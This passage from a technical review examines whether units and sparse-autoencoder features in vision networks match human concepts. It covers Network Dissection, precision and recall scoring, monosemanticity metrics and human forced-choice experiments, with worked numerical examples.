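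*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that even if the images that most strongly activate a feature look coherent, they may not establish whether the feature affects the network's behaviour. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) proposes naming a feature by activating it artificially while the network processes a blank white image.

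### From a small language model to image models

*Towards Monosemanticity* made SAEs popular. Bricken and colleagues studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons. One of these neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion examples of the layer's activations, and examined one with 4,096 features in detail. They argued that a typical feature was interpretable.

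They took no position on whether the model is really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They had looked for a metric for whether an SAE was working, like test error in most of machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. They also worried that some more powerful methods could extract features that the model itself can't access. An SAE is about as simple as one of the model's own layers, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

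By 2025, researchers were applying SAEs widely to image models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used 1.2 million ImageNet photographs to train SAEs on DINOv2, CLIP (which learns to match images with captions) and a ResNet classifier. The SAEs re-encoded the summary vector that each network produces for a whole image.

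One of Olson and colleagues' tests resembles Szegedy and colleagues' comparison but adds a score. ImageNet's classes form a hierarchy, in which an orca is a whale and a whale is a mammal. For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest group in the hierarchy containing them all. The feature's coverage is the share of that group's classes that activated it. A feature that responds to three of four kinds of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 0.75. If it also responds to submarines, the smallest common group becomes very large and the coverage falls to nearly 0.

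Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 SAE features had a coverage above 0.99, as did 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original units. At the random directions' rate, one would expect fewer than one such unit, so this test does not distinguish the units from random directions. This agrees with Szegedy and colleagues, and with the argument that single entries have no special status in a transformer.

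The SAE features did far better, but 479 is only about one in a thousand. A feature that responds to a single class also automatically gets a coverage of 1. Layer 36 had 90 features that responded to several classes and covered their group completely, which is more telling. These groups included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays. Part of the gap may come from sparsity, since a feature that is usually off has fewer chances to respond to a stray class.

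Olson and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on each network's original output and another on the SAE features. The table shows the percentage of images each classifier labeled correctly.

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs of the same classes | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
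| Pencil sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues say that SAE features improve generalisation to unfamiliar kinds of image. Their results support this only in part. Accuracy rose in 5 of the 12 comparisons outside ordinary ImageNet photographs, and for DINOv2 it fell by almost 9 points on artistic images. ResNet did worse throughout, and they suggest that this may be because it was trained only on ImageNet. In any case, the classifier uses all the features together, so its accuracy is not evidence that any one of them stands for a concept.

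In the same paper, Olson and colleagues apply SAEs to the image generator Stable Diffusion and to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They applied the Stable Diffusion SAE to the part that processes the text prompt, so its features represent words, before any image exists. In LLaVA, pictures of an object and questions about it activated many of the same features, but they call this finding preliminary.

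### Why a sparse description need not be a human one

The case for SAEs depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that activations are sums of a few nearly perpendicular directions, each of which stands for something people can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that training addresses only the mathematical part of this hypothesis. Having many features, nearly perpendicular directions and sparse codes does not guarantee that an SAE's features mean anything to a person. Klotz and colleagues likewise treat reconstruction and sparsity as checks on training rather than tests of meaning.

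The dumbbells with arms attached show how the objective can fail. Suppose a network stores "dumbbell" and "arm" in perpendicular directions, and both are always present at strength 1 in the training photographs. Two separate features have a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature pointing halfway between them produces the same reconstruction with an activation, and therefore a penalty, of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. Training therefore favours one feature for "dumbbell held by an arm", even though the network stores the two separately. A viewer who saw that feature's top images might well label it "dumbbell".

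Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs in 27 combinations of SAE type, image network and dataset. All of them reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89 to 99 per cent of the variation, but they did poorly on measures of interpretability. The sparsest SAEs, with under 1 per cent of their features active at once, had directions that overlapped strongly, while those with the most nearly perpendicular directions had about half of their features active. This may partly reflect differences between the three SAE types, and an SAE with half its features active is a poor test of a theory about sparse codes.

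*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that the design of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also limits which concepts it can isolate. In the standard design, a feature is active when a weighted sum of the network's activations exceeds a threshold, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. If a network stores an object's size along a single line, one such feature can pick out "large" and another "small", but none can be active for "medium" alone.

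### Curves and regions instead of directions

Many concepts vary continuously, and a single direction may not represent them well. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such cases in a language model. They describe curved structures in its activations, which they call manifolds. The activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, and those for colours lie on a curved surface, with hue varying around it and lightness along it. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from one value to the next, the model's output also changed smoothly, so the curves are not just an artefact of the plots.

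An SAE can describe a circle with four features, pointing up, down, left and right, which together reconstruct every point. It can also give each short stretch of the circle its own feature, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. The sparsity penalty favours tiling if enough features are available. For a point at 45 degrees, the penalty is $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$ with the four features, but 1 with a feature that points directly at it.

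When several features tile one continuous quantity, each covering part of its range, the top images for each feature look coherent. A viewer may then count a dozen concepts where the network stores a single quantity, much as with the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1.

In practice, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two. They trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial data built from known curved shapes in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the shapes most compactly when about four features were active at a time. With fewer active, they scattered each shape across unrelated features, and with more, many redundant features responded to the same points. Looking at one feature at a time can then miss the meaning or suggest a false one.

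This objection applies more to interpreting features one at a time than to SAEs themselves. If an SAE reconstructs the activations well, its features together preserve the curve, and Bhalla and colleagues recover many of the shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues also noted that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute.

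In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the hypothesis on DINOv2, an image network that describes each patch of an image with 768 numbers. They trained an SAE with 32,000 features on it and allowed 8 active features per patch. Some of the features that matter most for classification, which they call "Elsewhere" concepts, are active everywhere in an image except on the object. Someone who looked only at where such a feature is active would see grass or sky and could easily name it after the background.

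They also found that the SAE's directions overlapped more than the hypothesis predicts, and that some pairs pointed opposite ways and acted as two ends of one scale. They propose that concepts are bounded regions around typical examples. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures, and its activations would be the sum of these positions. This fits how a transformer works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which always lies between the vectors it averages, and the layer adds up the heads' outputs.

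This is still a hypothesis, based mostly on one network. If it is right, activation maximisation is a poor way to picture both directions and neurons, because the image with the highest value along the "rabbit" direction may lie well outside the region where the network represents rabbits.

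## Whether units match human concepts when their responses are scored

If a unit is a dog detector, it should be active where there are dogs in an image and inactive elsewhere. Researchers can use labelled images to count how often this holds. Le and colleagues did so for their face neuron and reported an accuracy. Later methods score whole layers against hundreds of concepts, and *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) describes the aim as translating "qualitative visualizations" into measurements. But different ways of counting can give very different results for the same unit.

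### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each channel of a convolutional layer as a rough attempt to outline one concept. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels. The scoring works as follows:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
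2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked area $M$.
4. Compare $M$ with the area $L$ that carries the concept's label, adding up over the images:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for a concept if the ratio exceeds 0.04. If a channel passes for several concepts, they keep the one with the highest ratio. To score a layer, they count how many different concepts have a detector in it.

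Suppose the images have 100,000 pixels, of which 2,000 are labelled "dog". The channel marks 500 pixels, and 100 of those are on dogs. The union contains $500 + 2{,}000 - 100 = 2{,}400$ pixels, so the score is $100/2{,}400 \approx 0.042$, which passes the cut-off, and the channel counts as a dog detector. Yet 80 per cent of the pixels it marks are not on dogs, and it misses 95 per cent of the dog pixels. This is still much better than chance, since 500 random pixels would include only about 10 on dogs. Passing the cut-off is therefore evidence that the channel's response is related to dogs, but "detector" is too strong a word for it.

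The cut-off has to be low partly because a channel can mark only 0.5 per cent of positions. In the example, a channel that marked nothing but dogs would score only $500/2{,}000 = 0.25$. If a concept covers more than about an eighth of all pixels, even a channel that never marks anything else will fail. A channel can also miss most dog pixels and still find every dog, for example by marking only their noses. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. The stable ranking is enough for comparing networks, but it is little evidence of how well any one unit matches its label.

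Network Dissection also checked its labels with human raters, who saw the 15 most activating patches for each unit in an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters agreed with. For those units, raters accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's labels, compared with 91 per cent of the human descriptions when a second group judged them. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Since the raters saw only the strongest responses, this check can't show whether a label fits a unit's weaker ones.

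Networks trained without labels had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. One of these networks was a kind of autoencoder that predicts some of an image's colour channels from the others. So the face and cat neurons of 2012 are not typical of what networks learn without labels.

### Rotating the units

Bau and colleagues used the same count to test Szegedy and colleagues' claim that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of the scene network's last convolutional layer, replacing them with 256 random mixtures of those channels, all perpendicular to one another.

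A small example shows what a rotation does. Suppose one channel has activation $d$ for dogs and another has activation $c$ for cars. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$\frac{c+d}{\sqrt 2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{c-d}{\sqrt 2}.$$

Rotation mixes the original channels, and the first mixture responds to both dogs and cars. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost. If most directions matched concepts as well as the original channels do, the number of concepts with a detector would have stayed roughly the same after the rotation, but it fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations reduced it less.

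In this layer, single units match named concepts far better than random directions do. This count is stronger evidence than the few rows of top images used to support the earlier claim.

This result doesn't settle the dispute over neurons versus directions, though, because Bau and colleagues compared the units with random directions. An SAE searches for good directions, which might match more concepts than the units do. How well concepts align with units also depends on the network. Olson and colleagues found no such advantage for the units of DINOv2. In AlexNet, batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent.

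### A unit whose top images are all cats

A unit's precision for a concept is the share of the images above some activation threshold that show the concept. Its recall is the share of all images of the concept that are above the threshold. The unit's top images give a viewer an impression of its precision at a very high threshold but no information about its recall.

Take an invented collection of 50,000 photographs, 2,000 of which show cats, and a unit with these results:

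| Images counted as active | Cats among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 100 | 100% | 5% |
| Top 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 15% |
| Top 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 30% |

The other 1,400 cats, 70 per cent of the total, give an activation of zero. Anyone who looked only at the top 100 images would still call this unit a cat detector. Perhaps it responds most strongly to close-ups of Siamese faces and, at lower activations, to anything with a dark centre and a pale surround. The evidence against the label is in the lower rows, where precision falls sharply long before most of the cats are included. The 5 per cent recall in the first row doesn't count against the label, because 100 images can contain at most 100 of the 2,000 cats.

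### "Object detectors" in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found real units like this. They ran AlexNet on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the responses of 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers. Different research groups had used different measures of selectivity, so Gale and colleagues applied several of them to the same units:

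- Precision among the 60 most activating images, for the most common class. Earlier researchers had called a unit an object detector if this exceeded 0.75.
- Class-conditional mean activation selectivity (CCMAS), which is $(\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A})/(\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A})$, where $\mu_A$ is the average activation for class $A$ and $\mu_{\neg A}$ the average for all other images.
- Recall at perfect precision, the share of a class that activates the unit more than any image outside the class does.
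- Maximum informedness, the highest value of recall plus specificity minus 1 at any threshold. Specificity is the share of other images below the threshold.

In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in the whole network was 0.08, for a unit that seemed to detect Monarch butterflies and had a precision of 0.97 and a CCMAS of 0.9. At least one image of another class activated this unit more strongly than 92 per cent of the Monarchs did.

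CCMAS is often high because a unit may output zero for nearly every image. If a unit's average activation is 2 for one class and 0.1 for the other images, the score is $1.9/2.1 \approx 0.90$, even if the unit outputs zero for most images in the class and a very high value for a few.

Gale and colleagues describe another Monarch unit in more detail. Its top 60 images included 59 of the collection's 1,241 Monarchs. They point out that this is a recall of only 5 per cent, but a perfect detector would have found only one more in 60 images. More tellingly, 72 Monarchs gave an activation of zero, and the rest were spread over the unit's whole range.

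They also report that more than 99 per cent of the images above this unit's best threshold were not Monarchs, though their other figures imply at most about 98.7 per cent. Only about one image in 580 is a Monarch, so even a unit with a recall of 94 per cent and a specificity of 88 per cent would produce about 75 false alarms for every Monarch it found. The unit therefore carries a lot of information about Monarchs but is not enough on its own to find them.

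Three units from newer networks, with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus", did no better. None reached a precision of 0.75, and at least one had a precision of 0, with no buses in its top 60 ImageNet photographs. On average, photographs of buses still activated the units more than other images did. Network Dissection used different photographs and compared pixels, which may explain part of the disagreement, but a bus detector ought to work on both collections.

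These results count against calling the units object detectors. But Gale and colleagues tested only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the units could still respond to something else a person could name. A unit that responded to orange and black patterns, for example, would score badly for every class. Gale and colleagues conclude that the Monarch unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other things.

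### How often people could name the pictures

Gale and colleagues also showed volunteers optimised images, made with a generator network to look realistic. Five or six people judged each unit's panel of 100 images. They were asked to say whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, to name it.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, names that fit the most activating photograph |
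|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

People could rarely name an object in the pictures for hidden units, and when they could, the name usually didn't fit the photograph that activated the unit most. However, the instructions were to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a good curve detector would have counted as a failure. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how many hidden units people can describe in simpler terms.

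The measures can diverge widely. Every participant saw an object in one unit's pictures, and their label for it was "dogs". The unit's most activating photograph was of a retriever, but the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, explain some of these disagreements with an imaginary unit that is active for pets. In a test on six images, the unit is active for two dogs and a cat, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The table scores four possible labels for it.

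| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Oikarinen and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

For a unit that responds to pets, precision can't distinguish the label "pet" from "animal", which is too broad, and recall can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a label fits them measures only precision, so it will favour broad labels.

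They turned this into two checks. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A good metric's score should fall in both cases. Of 18 metrics, only five passed: IoU, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The difference between average activations, which CCMAS rescales, failed, as did the common shortcut of testing a label on a unit's top images plus some random ones. The F1 score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only if both are high. For the invented cat unit, it is about 0.10 at the top 100 images and 0.20 at the top 1,000.

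Oikarinen and colleagues intend these checks as a minimum. Network Dissection's IoU passes them, but a good metric with a lenient cut-off can still result in units being labeled with concepts they match only weakly.

### Scoring SAE features by the similarity of their images

All the scores so far depend on labels, so they can't recognise a concept that nobody has annotated. The monosemanticity score avoids this problem. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe it as the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the feature:

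$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

Here $\tilde a_n$ is the feature's activation for image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of two images as measured by a separate network. The formula printed in their paper instead divides by the number of pairs, $N(N-1)$, which can't produce the scores near 1 that they report, because a sparse feature is inactive for nearly all pairs. Presumably they computed the weighted average.

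In a test of the score against human judgement, 71 people compared pairs of image sets and chose the set in each pair that looked more focused on one thing. Each set contained the 16 top images of one neuron or feature. The participants agreed with the score on 79 per cent of 1,000 questions. Agreement was 56 per cent when the two sets' scores were within 0.1 of each other and 94 per cent when they differed by more than 0.8.

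This is good evidence that the score tracks how uniform a feature's top images look. But a feature that responds only to close-ups of Siamese cats would score very well and still be a poor cat detector.

Pach and colleagues also found that the best original neuron in each CLIP layer they examined scored 0.01. The best SAE features scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the SAE had no more features than the layer had neurons. Part of this gap probably comes from the weighting. An original neuron tends to activate moderately for most images, so nearly all pairs of images count and the score approaches the similarity of two random photographs, regardless of what the neuron's top images look like.

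*Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) reports the monosemanticity score alongside class purity, the share of the images activating a feature that belong to its most common class. For SAEs on CLIP with 32 active features per image, the average monosemanticity was 0.50 but the average purity was only 0.22. Purity is biased against broad concepts, the opposite of the bias in precision judged by eye. A feature for dogs in general would respond to over a hundred ImageNet breeds and have a purity of about 0.01. When Jacquier and colleagues added a training penalty on activations too weak to be among the top 32, both scores rose, monosemanticity to 0.53 and purity to 0.28.

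### Matching features to annotated birds

Klotz and colleagues trained SAEs with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2, and compared the features with human labels in two datasets. CUB describes birds by attributes such as the colour and pattern of each body part, and COCO lists the objects in everyday scenes. The researchers counted a feature as active if its activation was above zero, and calculated an F1 score for each pair of feature and attribute.

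An SAE may split one attribute between several features, so the procedure can also match an attribute to a small group of features. It picks the feature that best matches the attribute, sets aside the images that feature covers, and picks another for the remaining images. It stops after three features, or earlier if adding one no longer improves the F1 score.

Suppose 100 birds have striped bellies. Feature A is active for 60 birds, 50 of them striped, so its F1 score is $2 \times 50/(60+100) \approx 0.63$. Feature B is active for 50 birds, some of which also activate feature A. Together the two features cover 100 birds, 80 of them striped, so the group's score is $2 \times 80/(100+100) = 0.80$. Groups consistently beat single features in the study, but still scored well below linear classifiers trained on the same activations to recognise the attributes. So the networks represent more about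 these attributes than the matched features capture.

A feature may match an attribute merely because the two often occur together. Klotz and colleagues therefore used their edited image pairs to check whether the matched features switched on when an attribute appeared and off when it disappeared. If the features for stripes switch on in 40 per cent of the pairs that add stripes, the features for a plain belly switch off in 30 per cent of the pairs that remove it, and none change in the wrong direction, the score is $0.4 - (-0.3) = 0.7$.

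For one type of SAE on the bird images, the match with the annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated for birds, but for everyday scenes the correlation was near zero with groups of features and negative with single features. A good match on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature responds to the attribute itself.

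They also scored an SAE with random weights and a set of random activations. For both, the annotation match dropped clearly and the response to edits fell almost to zero, but the average monosemanticity score barely changed. Although its inventors designed the score for single features, this result is still a serious problem for anyone who uses the average as evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

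### Predicting activations from a written explanation

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from research on language models, the autointerpretability score. It measures how well a written explanation of a feature predicts the feature's activations. Their version has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on an image network's activations for small patches of each image.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model, LLaVA, describe the textures, shapes and colours in every square.
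3. Take the ten images that activate a feature most. Give a language model, Gemma, the captions for five of them with the feature's activation in each square, and ask it what the feature responds to.
4. Give the language model this explanation together with captions for the other five images and five random ones. It predicts the activation in every square.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

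For one feature, Gemma's explanation was green vegetation, especially the textures and shapes of leaves and grass. Its predictions correlated at 0.76 with the feature's activations. They were often too high, for example 9 instead of 5, but correlation ignores differences in scale.

Chiaburu and colleagues applied the test to three types of sparse autoencoder, three image networks (DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT) and three datasets (CUB, Caltech 101 and 100 classes of ImageNet). Average scores for the 27 combinations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. In one combination, shuffling the captions lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions describe.

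People also did the explaining and predicting for two features, one for branches and one for water. Across 14 images, the scores of the 16 usable participants correlated at 0.62 with Gemma's. This only weakly supports the method, because the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87 and both features were easy to name.

The test also uses top images plus random ones, the sampling method that failed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. Five random photographs may include few that resemble the top images but don't activate the unit, so an explanation that is too broad can still score well.

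### Why the metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared their score with six standard measures across the 27 combinations. Three were reconstruction quality, the share of features that are active, and the monosemanticity score. The other three measured the SAE's structure: how much its directions overlap (coherence), how far they lie from real activations (the OOD score), and how many pairs of features are ever active together.

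Only three pairs of measures had a correlation beyond ±0.6, the threshold for counting it as high. All three pairs were among the share of active features, coherence and the OOD score, and only one correlated in the expected direction. The autointerpretability and monosemanticity scores did not correlate highly with each other or with any other measure.

Metrics are likely to disagree sometimes even if they all work. A feature for water might respond to lakes, puddles and the sea. Its activations would be easy to predict from the word "water", but its images would look less alike than those of a feature for one species of gull, so it could correctly score high on predictability and lower on visual similarity.

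The low monosemanticity scores may result from the formula Chiaburu and colleagues give, which divides by the number of pairs, though they attribute the scores to training on patches. Under that formula, a feature that responds at full strength to 10 identical images out of 1,000, and not at all to the rest, scores $10 \times 9/(1{,}000 \times 999) \approx 0.0001$, although it is perfectly consistent. With the weighted average it would score 1.

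The results fit this explanation. In all nine combinations of network and dataset, the SAE type with the most active features had the highest monosemanticity score and the sparsest type had the lowest. But the sparsest type had the best autointerpretability score in six of the nine. At least part of the disagreement between the two scores may therefore come from the formula rather than the features.

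The 27 combinations also involve only three types of SAE, and each data point is an average over many features. Two metrics could rate the same features in an SAE as clear and still rank whole SAEs differently. The low correlations show that a good score on one metric, such as reconstruction quality or average monosemanticity, doesn't guarantee good scores on the others. Because of these limits, though, they don't show that the features lack meaning or that every metric is useless. Someone who claims that a particular feature detects striped bellies needs to measure its precision and recall on striped bellies, and preferably its response when the stripes are edited out.

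## Whether the pictures help people predict what a unit does

Scores such as IoU compare a unit's activations with labels, so they don't measure whether pictures of the unit teach people about it, as they are meant to. Researchers can test this because someone who has understood a unit from its pictures should be able to predict how it responds to photographs they haven't seen.

### Choosing between two photographs

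In the usual test, a participant sees nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little. The participant must then say which of two new photographs activates the unit more, a task psychologists call a forced choice. Someone who learns nothing from the pictures should be right 50 per cent of the time.

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, were the first to use this forced-choice test on units in the middle of a network. They also asked participants to rate how intuitive they found the optimised images for three channels, on a scale from −100 to +100. Ratings of the same images varied greatly and averaged near the middle of the scale, although the researchers had chosen channels that seemed easy to interpret. These ratings can't be checked against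 the network, whereas the unit's activations determine the correct answer in the forced-choice test, so a clear but misleading image lowers the score.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, a 2023 paper that also uses the forced choice, gives another reason for measuring human judgements. For many everyday concepts, nobody can state necessary and sufficient conditions, so we can't use a definition to decide whether a unit represents one of them.

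However, participants can succeed at the test by matching colours and shapes, without being able to say what the unit detects.

### Optimised images help, but photographs help more

In Borowski and colleagues' first experiment, 10 people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels of GoogLeNet. They were right about half the time without pictures and 82 per cent of the time with optimised images, which is good evidence that these images contain information about the units and don't just reflect the regulariser. With top images from ImageNet, included only as a baseline, they were right 92 per cent of the time. They were also more confident with these photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

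In a second experiment, with 80 channels, 23 people answered correctly 72 per cent of the time with optimised images and 91 per cent with photographs. When they saw just one strongly activating picture, accuracy was 64 and 73 per cent respectively. The 13 laypeople did about as well as the 10 experts.

Nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment were hand-picked for being easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on them than on the randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against the worry that published pictures come from unusually clear units, but nine channels are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

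The photographs may have helped participants for reasons that have little to do with what activates the unit. If a unit responds to beaks, for example, most of its top images will show birds among leaves, and so will the test photograph that activates it strongly. A participant can then choose the right photograph by matching the leaves. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units respond to natural images, which is a fair defence if the aim is prediction. But Olah and colleagues recommend optimised images because they separate the cause of a response from the things that accompany it, and participants don't score higher on this test for knowing the difference.

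### Covering part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether optimised images help people see what causes a unit to respond. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. If optimised images isolate the cause of a response, they should help people see which square covers that cause.

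Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, judged 18 units of GoogLeNet. The group shown optimised images was right about 67 per cent of the time. The other three groups with pictures did equally well, at 66 to 67 per cent. One saw photographs, one saw a mixture of photographs and optimised images, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except at the spot that affected the unit most. The group without pictures was still right 60 per cent of the time.

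People can choose correctly more than 50 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the unit, because some parts of a photograph matter to most units. The researchers found that always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would be right 63 per cent of the time. Choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky, works equally well.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. Optimised images raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points here, compared with roughly 30 in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment.

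The scores were low partly because the task is hard. The two copies sometimes produced similar activations, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of what the unit responds to. Even the two lead researchers, who took the test, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. But these difficulties affected all the groups, and the optimised images gave no measurable advantage over photographs, even though this is the task they should suit best.

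### Nine networks of different sizes

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) returned to the task of choosing between two photographs and compared nine networks, using 84 units from each. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and two were trained on 400 million captioned images. For each network and type of picture, 63 people took part, so each unit received 30 answers.

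With photographs, participants answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Optimised images were less helpful in all seven networks for which the researchers made them; they left out the two vision transformers because they didn't trust the available method. The researchers found no sign that larger networks have clearer units, which they had thought possible because larger networks might rely less on superposition. ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse than GoogLeNet.

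The units were chosen at random, so the result bears on Olah and colleagues' claim that units are typically meaningful. The average of 80 per cent suggests that people can learn something from the pictures of a typical unit, at least about which photographs activate it very strongly or very weakly.

### Photographs closer to the middle of the range

These experiments used test photographs that activated the unit either very strongly or very weakly. In the 2023 study, one photograph ranked between about 181st and 200th by activation among roughly 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, and the other came from the opposite end of the ranking. Telling them apart requires only a rough idea of what activates the unit.

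Zimmermann and colleagues therefore repeated the test with less extreme photographs, using 80 units from each of two networks, ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with captions. Participants saw the same kind of reference pictures as before, but the strongly activating test photograph now came from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations.

Accuracy fell sharply when the test first moved from the extremes to the 99th percentile. With optimised images, it fell almost to chance, and the researchers didn't test them further. With photographs, it kept falling as the test got harder. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes didn't necessarily stay easy to predict.

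The first step, which the researchers describe as a small change, is large in terms of rank, from about 190th to about 12,800th, but a photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 per cent of all photographs do. Even in the hardest version, the researchers seem to have compared photographs near the 85th and 15th percentiles, leaving out the 70 per cent in between.

These middling activations matter because they are so common. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) estimates that the 100 most activating of 50,000 images account for only about 1.5 per cent of a ResNet-50 neuron's total impact. Predicting the unit's response to only those images would leave most of what it does unexplained. This is consistent with Geirhos and colleagues' theorem, since a function's highest and lowest points needn't determine its values in between.

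Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and to another further down, the reference pictures would show only the first. They checked the activations of 15 units and found a single smooth hump, so they concluded that a unit probably behaves similarly across this range. But this is weak evidence, because the distribution could also have one hump if cats mostly produced high activations and cars slightly lower ones, with enough overlap between them.

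People may also do worse on the harder tests because they can't apply a correct understanding of the unit precisely enough. The experiments average a channel's activation over the whole image, so a participant who correctly believes that a channel detects curves must still judge whether one large, faint curve outweighs several small ones. In a busy photograph, participants can also easily overlook the imperfect curves that often activate such a channel weakly.

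Testing explanations on the whole range of inputs gives a more complete evaluation. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) do this for written explanations in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. Most random images would reveal little about a unit that rarely responds, so the researchers show people informative images more often and correct for this in the calculation. This makes the evaluation about 30 times cheaper than choosing images uniformly.

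### Whether success at the extremes counts as evidence

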